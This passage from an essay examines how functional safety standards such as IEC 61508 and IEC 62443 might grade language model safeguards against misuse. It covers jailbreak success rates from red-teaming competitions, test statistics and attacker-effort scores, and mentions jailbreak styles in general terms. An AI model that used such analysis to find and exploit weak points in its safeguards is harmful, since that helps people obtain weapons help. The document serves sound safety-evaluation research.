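| Analysing and testing the program as it runs | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Semi-formal methods for requirements, such as diagrams with fixed rules | R | R | HR | HR |
| Formal (mathematical) methods for requirements | — | R | R | HR |
| Artificial intelligence for fault correction | — | NR | NR | NR |

The grades leave room for judgment. The semi-formal and formal rows are alternatives, so a team normally needs only one. A team may omit a highly recommended technique if it explains why. Omron's *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures from those recommended* sets out this rule for the hardware part of the standard, where some tables also state how effective each measure has to be. An outside assessor then checks the evidence. The 61508 Association's (2023) checklist for software assessors requires a development plan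 at every level and a strategy "indicative of the required SIL".

The table's last row concerns only AI that corrects faults, though engineers sometimes cite it as a ban on AI. According to TR 5469, the entry is under review. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) takes the row to mean that the standard recommends against AI from SIL 2 upwards, because AI makes it harder to achieve properties such as predictable behaviour and a design that people can understand and test. Those properties are a more serious obstacle than the row itself. Khlaaf points out that many of the techniques used to achieve them, including formal verification and comprehensive testing, do not carry over to machine learning models. A table for misuse safeguards would therefore need mostly different rows.

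The sketch below is only an illustration. Its levels are not SILs, and its rows and grades are invented, although some rows adapt ideas from IEC 61508.

| Practice | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written definition of the prohibited help, with borderline cases that experts have decided | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Automated attacks on every new version | R | HR | HR | HR |
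| Tests of many variants before closing any jailbreak | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Links from each prohibited item to the training data and tests that address it | R | R | HR | HR |
| Manual attacks by skilled people from outside the company | — | R | HR | HR |
| A separate classifier, trained on different data from the main model | — | R | HR | HR |
| Removal of the dangerous material from the training data | — | R | R | HR |
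| Access for anonymous users | — | — | NR | NR |

A developer would apply the table to one safety function at a time. Withholding help with biological weapons might need level 4, while refusing to write insults might need level 1 or no level. A company that wanted to skip outside testers at level 3 would have to justify this to an assessor.

Two of the rows correspond to techniques that TR 5469 reinterprets for AI. One is the diverse monitor, a second program that watches the first. The report allows the monitor to be another AI system, but advises engineers to consider diversity in the training data as well as in the software. The other is traceability, which is a problem because it can be hard to define every case a safety goal covers. The report's example is the goal of detecting every pedestrian on the road, including cases such as a person in a wheelchair. "Refuse all help with chemical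 weapons" is at least as vague. A developer could link each item on a list of cases to some training examples, but could not show that those examples caused the refusal.

A table like this also needs some measure of effort. Otherwise a company could hire two outsiders for an afternoon and claim to meet the fifth row. The row could specify how effective the testing must be, as the hardware tables do, though someone would first have to define effective testing.

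### How functional safety bodies treat AI

TR 5469 sorts AI along two axes. One is technology class, which describes how far engineers can assure the technology. Existing functional safety standards are enough for class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk sufficiently. One product can contain several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the network itself is more likely to be class II or III.

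Usage levels describe what the AI does:

- A1 covers AI that can make automated decisions within a safety-related system, and A2 covers AI in such a system that cannot, for example because it only runs diagnostics.
- B1 and B2 make the same distinction for AI that engineers use only during development.
- C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the function has to act.
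- D covers AI that has no effect on the safety function because engineers have isolated it.

On these definitions, refusal training and a classifier that blocks weapons instructions would both be at A1. A tool that only suggests suspicious accounts to staff might be at A2 or C. The report offers no suitable requirements for class III technology at any level from A1 to C. So if assessors put today's large networks in class III, the orthodox approach would have no recognised way to grade the most important safeguards.

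Industrial engineers can often avoid this by keeping AI out of the safety function. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a design that uses AI to show plant operators how leaked hydrogen will spread, but leaves the emergency shutdown to an independent conventional controller. The paper therefore claims level D. Chatbot developers have no such controller, because conventional logic can match banned phrases but cannot recognise every disguised description of a nerve agent synthesis.

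Deliberate misuse is mostly outside the report's scope. The report includes reasonably foreseeable misuse in risk assessment, but a note excludes the control of malevolent action arising from a cyber security threat. Its section on malicious inputs says that existing standards are insufficient against inputs that make a model compute the wrong answer. The attacks it considers are ones like stickers that make a vision system misread an object. The report also allows engineers to omit protection in some cases when the only possible victims are the attackers themselves. That exemption would rarely apply to jailbreaks, because the person who asks for a weapon is usually not its target.

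Ladkin (2024) notes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the report is also only guidance, although courts tend to treat such documents as a sign of good practice. Ladkin agrees that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose inner workings are hard to analyze, and adds that statistical alternatives remain controversial for safety-related software.

Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. Specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing it together, according to BSI, the British standards body. *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3, which covers examples, had reached the committee draft stage, and comments on it closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety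 and AI systems — Part 3*. The hydrogen paper still described the specification as under development in October. The original proposal, BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems*, includes in its scope "general considerations on how security threats can affect safety of an AI system". That could cover attacks on a classifier, but it is much less than a set of requirements for resisting users who want prohibited help.

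*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, sets out ten "pillars of assurance" for AI in safety-related systems. It says that the methods for building AI differ greatly from those in conventional standards, and that engineers should close the gap with alternative safety arguments. It recommends precaution where there is uncertainty and the consequences could be severe. One pillar is security, which the guide organises around confidentiality, integrity and availability. These categories suit attacks on a company's data or systems better than jailbreaks, which need not steal a file or take a service offline.

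Diemert and colleagues (2023) come closest to a graded scheme in *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence*. They keep the principle that higher risk demands more rigorous work, but also consider the complexity of the AI component's task, which they judge by how varied its inputs are and how non-deterministic its outputs are. They combine this complexity with the ordinary SIL to produce an "AI-SIL", which engineers use to choose development and verification techniques. A chatbot that accepts any text and can return any text would presumably score near the top for complexity. But their examples come from cars, aircraft and medicine, and neither complexity nor the SIL measures how hard someone is trying to make the component fail. Engineers would have to account for attackers in the hazard analysis.

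### Whether rigour delivers reliability

The main objection to all these schemes is that little evidence connects the rigour of a process to the failure rate of the product. IEC 61508 places software developed through a more rigorous process in a band with ten times fewer failures, but nobody derived that factor of ten from measurements of software.

Measurements are hard to get because the targets are so strict. Suppose a function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than 10⁻⁷ times per hour, the weaker limit for SIL 3. If its true rate λ were exactly at that limit, the probability of seeing no failures in t hours would be e^(−λt). To bring this down to 5%, so that a clean record would be reasonably convincing, engineers need

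t ≈ 3 / λ = 3 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours

or about 3,400 years. A thousand machines could supply that in three and a half years, provided that they all ran the same software in similar conditions and somebody recorded every failure. Comparing techniques would take many such records. Meanwhile the teams that apply the tables may get little help. *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508* complains that guidance between revisions comes from commercial training courses, and that two British ones touch on software methods "hardly at all".

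Defenders reply that the tables were never meant to measure anything. Khlaaf says that the methods are well established as effective for conventional software, but that their purpose is to reduce risk, which other kinds of analysis have to identify. An engineer can also see why many of the techniques work without using statistics. A proof that the brake routine never waits for a menu rules out that bug, however often the rest of the program fails. And a number with no evidence behind it would be worse than a grade that openly reflects only the effort made.

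This defends the ranking well, but the tenfold steps only weakly. It also depends on knowing why the techniques work, which is harder for language model safeguards. Nobody can prove that a model never responds to a story as it would to a permitted request. More rigorous testing may not make up for this. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) argues that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that everyday techniques "do not scale in rigour". In the sketch, several of the differences between level 2 and level 4 are just stricter requirements for the same practices.

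Jailbreaks, unlike software bugs in a shutdown system, are common enough to study. The same testers could attack products from developers who had followed level 1 practices and products from developers who had followed level 3 practices, without waiting thousands of years for a result. If the level 3 products were jailbroken just as quickly, the grades would be worthless. The quick bypass of Fable 5 cannot settle the question, because there was no less thoroughly tested version to compare it with.

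## The view that misuse resistance can carry a number

A regulator could ask how often the safeguards fail instead of grading how carefully a developer worked. Orthodox functional safety engineers avoid this question for design faults, because a design fault causes a failure every time an input triggers it. Supporters of measurement accept this, but point out that nobody knows when such an input will arrive, and that its arrival can have a probability.

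### A probability over inputs

Suppose workers lift the cover of the blade machine 1,000 times a year, and the maintenance menu that keeps the brake off happens to be open on two of those occasions. The interlock then fails on 0.2% of demands. An engineer who saw only the accident log could not tell whether the cause was the menu or a slightly unreliable switch.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives the general formula. Let Pr(x) be the share of inputs in use that are x, and let e(x) be 1 if a trained network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Then

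probability of failure = Σ e(x) · Pr(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. The network is deterministic, so e(x) never changes, and chance enters only through Pr(x). Language models pick their words partly at random, so for jailbreaks e(x) would be the probability that prompt x obtains prohibited help. A prompt that works three times in ten and makes up 1% of attempts adds 0.003 to the total. If it became popular and made up half of all attempts, it would add 0.15, although nobody had touched the model. The number therefore describes a model together with the people who are attacking it.

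Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, argue that safety engineers should use such numbers for components that learn from data. The standards already set a numerical target for the whole safety function, and systematic faults contribute to its real failure rate even if the calculation leaves them out. Learned components are likely to keep some faults despite developers' efforts, and good methods exist for estimating how often inputs will trigger them. They would still require developers to remove faults as far as is reasonably practicable, but as a separate line of argument, because careful design helps a component reach its target but isn't evidence that it has done so.

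Their example is a camera component that reports to a car whether there is a stop sign ahead. The dangerous failure is a confident report of "no stop sign" when there is one; a miss that comes with a warning doesn't count. They set the target rate for this failure at 0.002 and ask for 99.99% confidence. In a test with 100,000 pictures of stop signs on German public roads, a rate of 0.002 would mean 200 such failures. To allow for chance at that confidence level, the component passes only with fewer than 149.

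The car might also cross into France, or Germany might redesign its signs. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the intended scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component fails on all of it:

failure probability ≤ p_test × (1 − p_out) + p_out

Here p_test is the upper limit from the test and p_out is the share of inputs from outside the scope. If p_out is 0.0005, the test has to show a rate of 0.0015 instead of 0.002.

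This correction is small for a stop sign detector, but it could be the largest term for misuse, since a new jailbreak is almost by definition something the testers did not try. Suppose a model fails on 1.4% of tested attacks and 5% of real attempts use techniques missing from the test. The formula gives 0.014 × 0.95 + 0.05, or about 6.3%, and even a perfect test result could not bring it below 5%. This is pessimistic because the formula counts every unfamiliar attack as a success, while models refuse many of them. But a lower figure would need evidence about techniques that nobody has seen. Kläs and colleagues say p_out, the 5% in this example, usually cannot be estimated from statistics alone and needs expert judgment, which is easier to trust about car journeys than about attackers.

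Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, applies the idea to a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a restricted area. A neural network looks for a No Entry sign in 12 successive camera images, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. The system is required to miss a sign on fewer than 1 in 5,000 taxi runs. Pai treats each image as an independent trial, as if the network's errors were random hardware failures, and calculates that the system can meet this requirement if the network misses the sign in up to about 12% of images. The limit for the network is set slightly lower, at 10%, which gives the system about a 1 in 20,000 chance of missing the sign because the network missed it in seven or more images.

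Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. If glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case where all 12 images succeed or fail together, the system would miss one sign in ten, which is 2,000 times worse than the calculation suggests. Pai therefore uses the random model only to set the requirement and says that engineers must verify it with realistic, correlated images. Misuse attempts are also correlated, because a posted jailbreak that works for one person will probably work for others who paste it in.

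Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, are more optimistic. They suggest that safety cases for learned components might eventually be better than those for ordinary software, for which engineers usually don't calculate a probability. They would use generalisation bounds, which are mathematical upper limits on a model's error on new inputs. But they concede that the bounds available for deep networks were still orders of magnitude away from the errors researchers measured. The bounds also normally assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training data, and an attacker has every reason to choose inputs that don't.

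### How many tests a target requires

Suppose testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true probability of failure were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the probability is below p, the testers need that chance to be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001 this gives 2,994.2, so they need 2,995 attempts. When p is small, a good approximation is 3/p.

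| Level | PFD must be below | Failure-free tests that support this | Tests listed in Annex D |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 | 29 | 300 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 | 299 | 3,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 | 2,995 | 30,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 | 29,956 | 300,000 |

The last column comes from Annex D of IEC 61508-7, where the standard does allow statistics for software. IEC (2000) offers the annex as "initial guidelines" for existing software with a record of use, such as operating systems and compilers. Its test counts are ten times higher because they are calculated for the strict end of each band, which is 0.0001 for SIL 3. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, use the lenient end and get roughly the smaller numbers. As a result, 3,000 tests without a failure support SIL 3 by their count and SIL 2 by IEC's.

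A clean record does not qualify software for a SIL, as a contributor to the mailing list thread *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* tells an engineer who thought longer testing would justify a higher level. Tests can only provide evidence that the software is as reliable as the required level implies.

The annex attaches conditions to its simplest test:

- The test inputs have the same distribution as the demands in real operation.
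- The tests are independent with respect to the cause of a failure.
- The testers have an adequate way of detecting every failure.
- There are more than 100 tests, and none of them fails.

Anyone who relies on past use must also show that the software version is identical to the one previously used. A developer who retrained a model or updated a classifier would have to start counting use from zero again, although such updates are how developers deal with new jailbreaks.

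Ladkin and Littlewood think that engineers underestimate these conditions, especially the one about distribution. They insist that future inputs must follow exactly the same distribution as past ones, and give an example much like the blade interlock. Some critical software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs opens, and the safety function routinely fails in that mode. The operating records leave out these cases because nobody regards maintenance as normal use. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces the combination, the software will occasionally fail, even though its record shows no failures. They add in a footnote that a malicious insider who knew the combination could make the function fail almost continually. A jailbreak is a combination of this kind, but outsiders can search for it too.

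Whether tests are independent depends partly on what counts as one test. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, explains that the statistics suit software that returns to the same initial state after each use. A chatbot does this when a user opens a new conversation, if it keeps no memory of earlier ones. The natural unit is therefore a whole conversation rather than a message, because each message builds on the ones before it. Tests also fail to be independent if they resemble one another too closely. If a model refuses all 2,995 rewordings of the wartime chemist story, the tester has good evidence about that story but very little about attacks that use ciphers.

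Few specialists seem content with Annex D. Jones (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, quotes an engineer who reported almost universal agreement that it "is not enough" but much disagreement about what to add. IEC (2026) lists a revised annex, with new explanations and examples, among the changes in the third edition of Part 7.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose using a small test to predict the rare failures that a large one would find, which would reduce the amount of testing needed. An ordinary test records only whether the model gave the prohibited answer, while their method estimates the probability that it would give that answer to each prompt, even when the probability is far too small for the answer to appear in a handful of tries. A prompt with a probability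 of one in a million looks safe in an ordinary test, but that probability indicates how close the model is to failing.

They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of prompts grows. Under their scaling law, its logarithm shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast for 10,000 prompts is 10⁻², and for 100,000 it is 10⁻¹. A developer who had seen no failures in testing could then expect some prompts in service to cause a failure one time in ten. The forecasts held over up to three orders of magnitude in the number of prompts, for behaviours that included help with dangerous chemical synthesis.

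This forecast yields much more information from each test than the zero-failure formula does, and developers can use it to spot a risk before anything has gone wrong. It can predict what happens when a million people instead of a thousand send the kinds of prompts already tested, which ordinary testing misses, but it can't predict the effects of a new kind of attack.

### Current measurements

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's safety tests on AI models, gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For help with chemical weapons, the chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures are 2.9% and 6.2%. The attacks include single prompts and longer conversations. Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions with cash prizes, and keeps the benchmark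 questions private to keep them out of training data.

Such a rate supports a target more firmly when it is based on more attempts. Seven successes in 500 attempts and 140 in 10,000 both give 1.4%, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 2.6% in the first case and about 1.6% in the second.

In Gray Swan's November competition, the rates ran from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Taken as a PFD, 11.4% would be too high for any level, because, as *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out, there is no SIL 0. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% per message, but only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke anything. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance, someone who sent 100 messages would have had a 94% chance of at least one break. So either most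 of the unsuccessful participants gave up early or success depended heavily on the participant, and probably both are true. The successful participants averaged 133 breaks each, which suggests that people who found something that worked used it again. An average over all participants is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker can do.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, goes further and turns its measurements into grades. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight models with downloadable weights 264 prohibited requests, first in plain form and then disguised with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% across the eleven techniques they analysed. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses when the requests were disguised. These models may be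 robust, or they may have failed to understand the disguised requests or refused them because they looked like jailbreaks. These percentages are not comparable with Gray Swan's because the requests range from weapons to defamation, and in most categories a response counts as unsafe if it merely endorses the harmful act.

The benchmark has five grades. A model is Excellent if at most 0.1% of its responses are unsafe. The other grades depend on how its rate compares with that of a fixed reference model:

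| Grade | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | at most 0.1% of all responses |
| Very Good | up to half the reference model's rate |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times that rate |
| Fair | from 1.5 to just under 3 times that rate |
| Poor | 3 times that rate or more |

These grades work differently from integrity levels, despite the resemblance. Engineers derive a SIL from the harm that an authority will tolerate, whereas four of these grades depend on how another model performed. A model graded Good could have far too little resistance to misuse for chemical weapons and more than anyone needs for defamation.

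The Excellent grade does have an absolute threshold, but the test is too small to support it. If each plain request went to a model once, a single unsafe response would be a rate of 0.38%, so only a perfect score could earn the grade. By the zero-failure formula, a perfect score on 264 requests supports only a claim that the rate is below 1.1%, which is 11 times the threshold. The disguised requests could give up to 2,904 responses per model, close to the 2,995 required, but these would not be independent tests because they repeat the same 264 requests in eleven disguises.

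The judges make mistakes as well. Maple and colleagues used a group of language models to decide which responses were unsafe, and found that such judges tend to flag safe ones as unsafe. These errors are on the cautious side, but in a test that allows no failures, a single false flag fails the model. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000, a perfect model would fail a test of 2,995 attempts about 95% of the time. People would have to check every flagged response, and they disagree too. When nine reviewers rated 40 responses, their agreement score was 0.88 on the final verdict but only 0.63 on whether a response gave real help.

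### A rate per attempt and a rate per hour

For a public service, rating GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse at SIL 1 would be wrong by a factor of tens of thousands. The model's 1.4% does lie between 0.01 and 0.1, but that is the SIL 1 band for functions that are rarely needed.

The band for rare demands assumes that a safety function has to act about once a year at most. An attacker can try 50 times in an afternoon. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

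1 − (1 − 0.014)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51

With Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7%, an attacker reaches even odds after only 12 attempts.

A public service also has many attackers. Assume that people make 1,000 attempts a day to get help with chemical weapons, and that each has a 1.4% chance. The safeguards then fail

1,000 × 0.014 / 24 ≈ 0.58 times per hour

For frequent demands, SIL 1 requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. The service's rate is about 58,000 times that limit.

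The two scales agree for a function that acts once a year, since both then allow a SIL 1 function about one failure a decade. They diverge when demands are more frequent. At 1,000 attempts a day, a 1.4% failure rate means about 5,100 failures a year.

The two probabilities also measure different things. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains that IEC's average PFD reflects the share of time a device is unavailable and was designed mainly for hardware. A valve that is stuck now will still be stuck a minute later, so 50 attempts to close it are little more likely to include a failure than one. Gray Swan's rate is the probability that an attempt to break the model succeeds, and each further attempt gives the attacker another chance.

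To reach SIL 1 with 1,000 attempts a day, the safeguards could let through at most one attempt in about 4.2 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 12.5 million independent attempts without a success, more than twice the number of messages in Gray Swan's November competition. If the evidence came only from the service's own traffic, collecting it would take 34 years. A busier service would gather attempts faster, but it would also have to show a proportionally lower success rate per attempt, so it would still take 34 years. Ladkin and Littlewood's table for continuous functions gives the same result, 300,000 hours (about 34 years) without a failure.

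Supporters of assigning a number could reply that most of these failures are not dangerous, since few people who get past a safeguard could make a chemical weapon. They might define a demand as a whole campaign by someone who could. Such campaigns may well occur less than once a year, in which case the scale for rare demands would apply. But the PFD would then be the chance that the whole campaign succeeds, rather than a single attempt. For a campaign of 50 independent attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra, it is 0.51, which is outside every band. Bringing it below 0.1, the ceiling for SIL 1, would require a success rate of about 0.2% per attempt. That rate would be low enough only if the attacker stopped at 50 attempts and learned nothing from the refusals.

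## The view that safeguards should be graded by attacker effort

Real attackers don't stop at 50 attempts, and they learn from refusals. Valves wear out regardless of anyone's intent, and people trigger ordinary software bugs by accident, but a jailbreak happens because an intelligent person looked for one. Some would conclude that jailbreaks are neither random nor systematic failures, and that the right precedent is security engineering, which grades a defence by the attackers it can keep out.

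Braband (2017), in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, makes a similar case for railway signalling. Statistics on past attacks are a poor guide to risk, which can change suddenly when somebody discovers a new vulnerability, and targeted attacks don't happen at random. But Braband calls both the attacks and the flaws they exploit systematic. The claim that jailbreaks are neither random nor systematic failures is therefore only half right. The flaw fits the definition of a systematic failure well enough, but IEC 61508 has no way to grade the person searching for it.

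### Where functional safety hands over to security

IEC 61508 leaves countermeasures against attackers to security standards, but its hazard analysis still has to consider attackers. At the blade machine, analysts would ask whether the cover switch might stick and also whether somebody might tape it down. Where an attack is reasonably foreseeable, the standard recommends a separate threat analysis. Other documents help engineers who have to meet both safety and security requirements. One is the technical report IEC TR 63069, which iTeh Standards' *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* describes as guidance for system integrators, vendors and service providers. Another, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), covers security countermeasures for the control systems that protect machine operators.

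This division of labour works in a plant because most demands on a safety function come from the process itself. When a vessel over-pressurises, for example, a valve closes, and security engineers make sure nobody has tampered with the valve. But every demand on a chatbot's misuse safeguards is someone's attempt to get prohibited help, so if attackers are left to security engineers, the safety standard covers almost none of the problem.

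### Levels defined by attackers

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. Each of its four security levels (SLs) describes the kind of attacker that a defence should withstand. The definitions below follow Braband's *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), and the typical attackers come from a table in Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*.

| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation | Typical attacker |
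|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Unintentional | An individual's | None | None | Someone who makes a mistake |
| SL 2 | Simple | Few | Generic | Low | A lone hacker |
| SL 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control | Moderate | A hacktivist or terrorist group |
| SL 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control | High | A nation state |

Engineers first divide a system into zones and the connections between them. They then give each zone a level for each of seven kinds of requirement: identifying users, controlling what users may do, system integrity, confidentiality, restricting data flows, responding to events, and availability. This produces a row of seven digits, such as (4, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 2), and there are 16,384 possible rows. The standard lists the measures required for each level.

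A single grade would often be too strict for some requirements. Braband gives the example of a safety system in which confidentiality matters little and encrypting all the data would complicate maintenance. A chatbot might likewise need SL 3 for control of use but only SL 1 for availability, because an outage would not help anyone obtain weapons instructions.

The standard also distinguishes the level a zone needs, the level its components could support if configured correctly, and the level the finished system achieves. exida's *IEC 62443 Levels, Levels and More Levels* warns that security levels may look like SILs but engineers need to view them in their own context.

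### Why a security level is not a SIL

Many engineers would like the two scales to match. Dale Peterson's *Security Assurance Levels* (2010) explains that security professionals would love a level that gave an expected rate of compromise, as a SIL does for dangerous failures. In *IEC TR 63069*, a mailing list post, Ladkin (2019) describes how people tend to end up equating the scales. A developer wants to use a security component with SL 3 in a SIL 3 safety function, for which the software needs SC 3. The documents that would support SC 3 don't exist, because the developer was building security software. So somebody declares that SL 3 corresponds to SIL 3, and may try to write this into a standard. Ladkin had dealt with the idea at least four times in a few years.

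Braband's objection is that the two scales measure different things, and a failed draft of IEC 62443's part on risk assessment shows the trouble this causes. The draft followed the same logic as the calculation for the chemical vessel. Analysts rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiplied them, divided by a tolerable risk of 4, made a small correction and rounded down:

target SL = ⌊(likelihood × impact) / 4 − 1/4⌋, up to a maximum of 4

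A likely event (4) with a major impact (4) gives 3.75, which rounds down to SL 3. A possible event (3) with a moderate impact (3) gives exactly 2, which corresponds to SL 2.

Braband found almost every step of this faulty. Nobody had justified the 4. The ratings only rank events, so an impact of 4 need not be twice as bad as an impact of 2, and multiplying the ratings is meaningless. In similar schemes, two scenarios with the same product can differ in actual risk by a factor of almost 1,000. The formula also gives one digit, but the standard requires seven. Above all, the formula treats SL 3 as an amount of risk reduction, while the rest of the standard defines it by a type of attacker, and nobody had explained how the two relate. The draft was voted down, and the committee had to start again.

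A better formula might avoid several of these faults, but the last would remain because an SL 2 defence has no single failure rate. It should nearly always stop a lone hacker but may nearly always fail against an intelligence service. A SIL 2 function, by contrast, fails on fewer than one demand in 100, whoever makes the demand.

Part of the analogy holds. Braband thinks engineers can follow the same process for security as for safety, treating threats as a particular kind of hazard. An authority still sets a target before the design begins, and assessors compare the result with it. The scales also overlap at the bottom, because SL 1 covers mistakes and foreseeable misuse, which safety engineers have to deal with anyway. Braband finds that railway safety standards directly cover more than half of the 41 requirements for SL 1, and that good practice usually covers another quarter. Braband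 would therefore build SL 1 into every safety-related signalling system.

For the higher levels, Braband describes a German railway standard that sets the target security level (SL) according to the attacker's capabilities, without estimating likelihood. Analysts score a realistic attacker's resources and know-how from 2 to 4. An attacker with low resources and common know-how requires SL 2. One with extended resources requires SL 4 whatever their know-how, because money can buy skill. Analysts then lower the target by one level in total if the attacker would have to be on site, if investigators could trace the attack, or if the attack could do only limited damage.

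The rule gives plausible answers when applied to a chatbot. Defending against a group that wants a nerve agent and has medium resources and common know-how would require SL 3. An anonymous service gets no reduction from that level, because the group could attack from anywhere and the damage could be great. A service that verified its users' identities might need only SL 2, although that assumes the group cares about being traced.

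### Scoring what an attack requires

The railway rule gives the strength a defence should have. To find out how strong a product actually is, evaluators can use the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products such as smart cards. They look for attacks that work and calculate the "attack potential" each one requires. In version 3.1 of the evaluation methodology, they add up points for five factors:

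| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time taken | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for one month, 7 for two, 10 for three, 13 for four, 15 for five, 17 for six, 19 for longer |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 if public, 3 if restricted, 7 if sensitive, 11 if critical |
| Opportunity for access | 0 if unlimited, 1 if easy, 4 if moderate, 10 if difficult |
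| Equipment | 0 if standard, 4 if specialised, 7 if made to order, 9 if several kinds are made to order |

The easiest attack determines the product's rating. If that attack scores below 10 points, the product gets no rating. A score of 10 to 13 means the product resists attackers with basic potential; 14 to 19, enhanced-basic potential; 20 to 24, moderate potential; and 25 or more, high potential.

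It would be hard for a public chatbot to score well. Anyone can reach it at any time with an ordinary computer, and an attacker may need no inside knowledge, so only time and expertise would earn points. If an expert found a universal jailbreak in three weeks, the chatbot would score 10 (4 for time and 6 for expertise), the lowest score that gets any rating. To resist attackers with high potential, it would need 25 points, which means every practicable attack would have to take experts in several fields more than five months (17 for time and 8 for expertise). Making accounts difficult to get would add 10 points, which would reduce the time required for the same rating to more than one month.

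The points are a convention, like the tenfold steps between SILs. Nobody derived them from the effort that real attacks required, and a score of 20 does not correspond to any particular probability that an attack will succeed.

### Effort in place of time

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, wanted such a probability. The US Department of Defense then ranked computer systems by the safeguards their designers had included, and they objected that nobody could infer from such a rank how a system would behave under attack. Reliability engineers measure how long a system runs before it fails. This does not work for deliberate attacks, since a system that nobody attacks can run forever without a breach. They therefore proposed to replace time with the effort an attacker spends, which includes money, hours, experience and ability.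 If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the system's security is

R(e) = P(E > e)

or the probability that it withstands an attack that costs e.

In the simplest case, each unit of effort has the same small chance of success, as in the model of random hardware failures. If the average effort to a breach is m, the probability that the safeguard withstands effort e is R(e) = exp(−e/m). If m is 100 expert hours, someone who spends ten hours fails with probability exp(−0.1), or about 90%. But if 100 people each spend ten hours, the probability that all of them fail is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so a breach is almost certain.

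Littlewood and colleagues doubted that real attacks are this simple. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, which should lower their chance of success per hour, but they also learn about the system as they go, which should raise it. The two effects might roughly cancel, but only experiments could show this. Attackers may also invent methods that neither they nor the system's owner imagined at the start, so there is no fixed set of inputs to sample from.

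Some of the same researchers joined a pilot experiment that year. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993), which describes the experiment, assumes that nobody can guarantee complete security in most contexts. Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche later calculated how hard it would be for an attacker to exploit the known vulnerabilities of a large working system, in *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*.

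Measuring effort has one clear advantage over an attack success rate, which depends on both the model and who is attacking it. R(e) describes only the system's resistance to a given amount of effort, and the amount of effort attackers spend each month is a separate figure. An owner needs both figures to estimate how often breaches will occur.

### Effort as a grade for AI models

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, grades its safeguards roughly as IEC 62443 does. Its Frontier AI Safety Framework, published in February 2025 according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework* (2025), has four Deployment Mitigation Levels. The highest, which is close to SL 4, requires safeguards that should withstand misuse attempts even by state-supported attackers.

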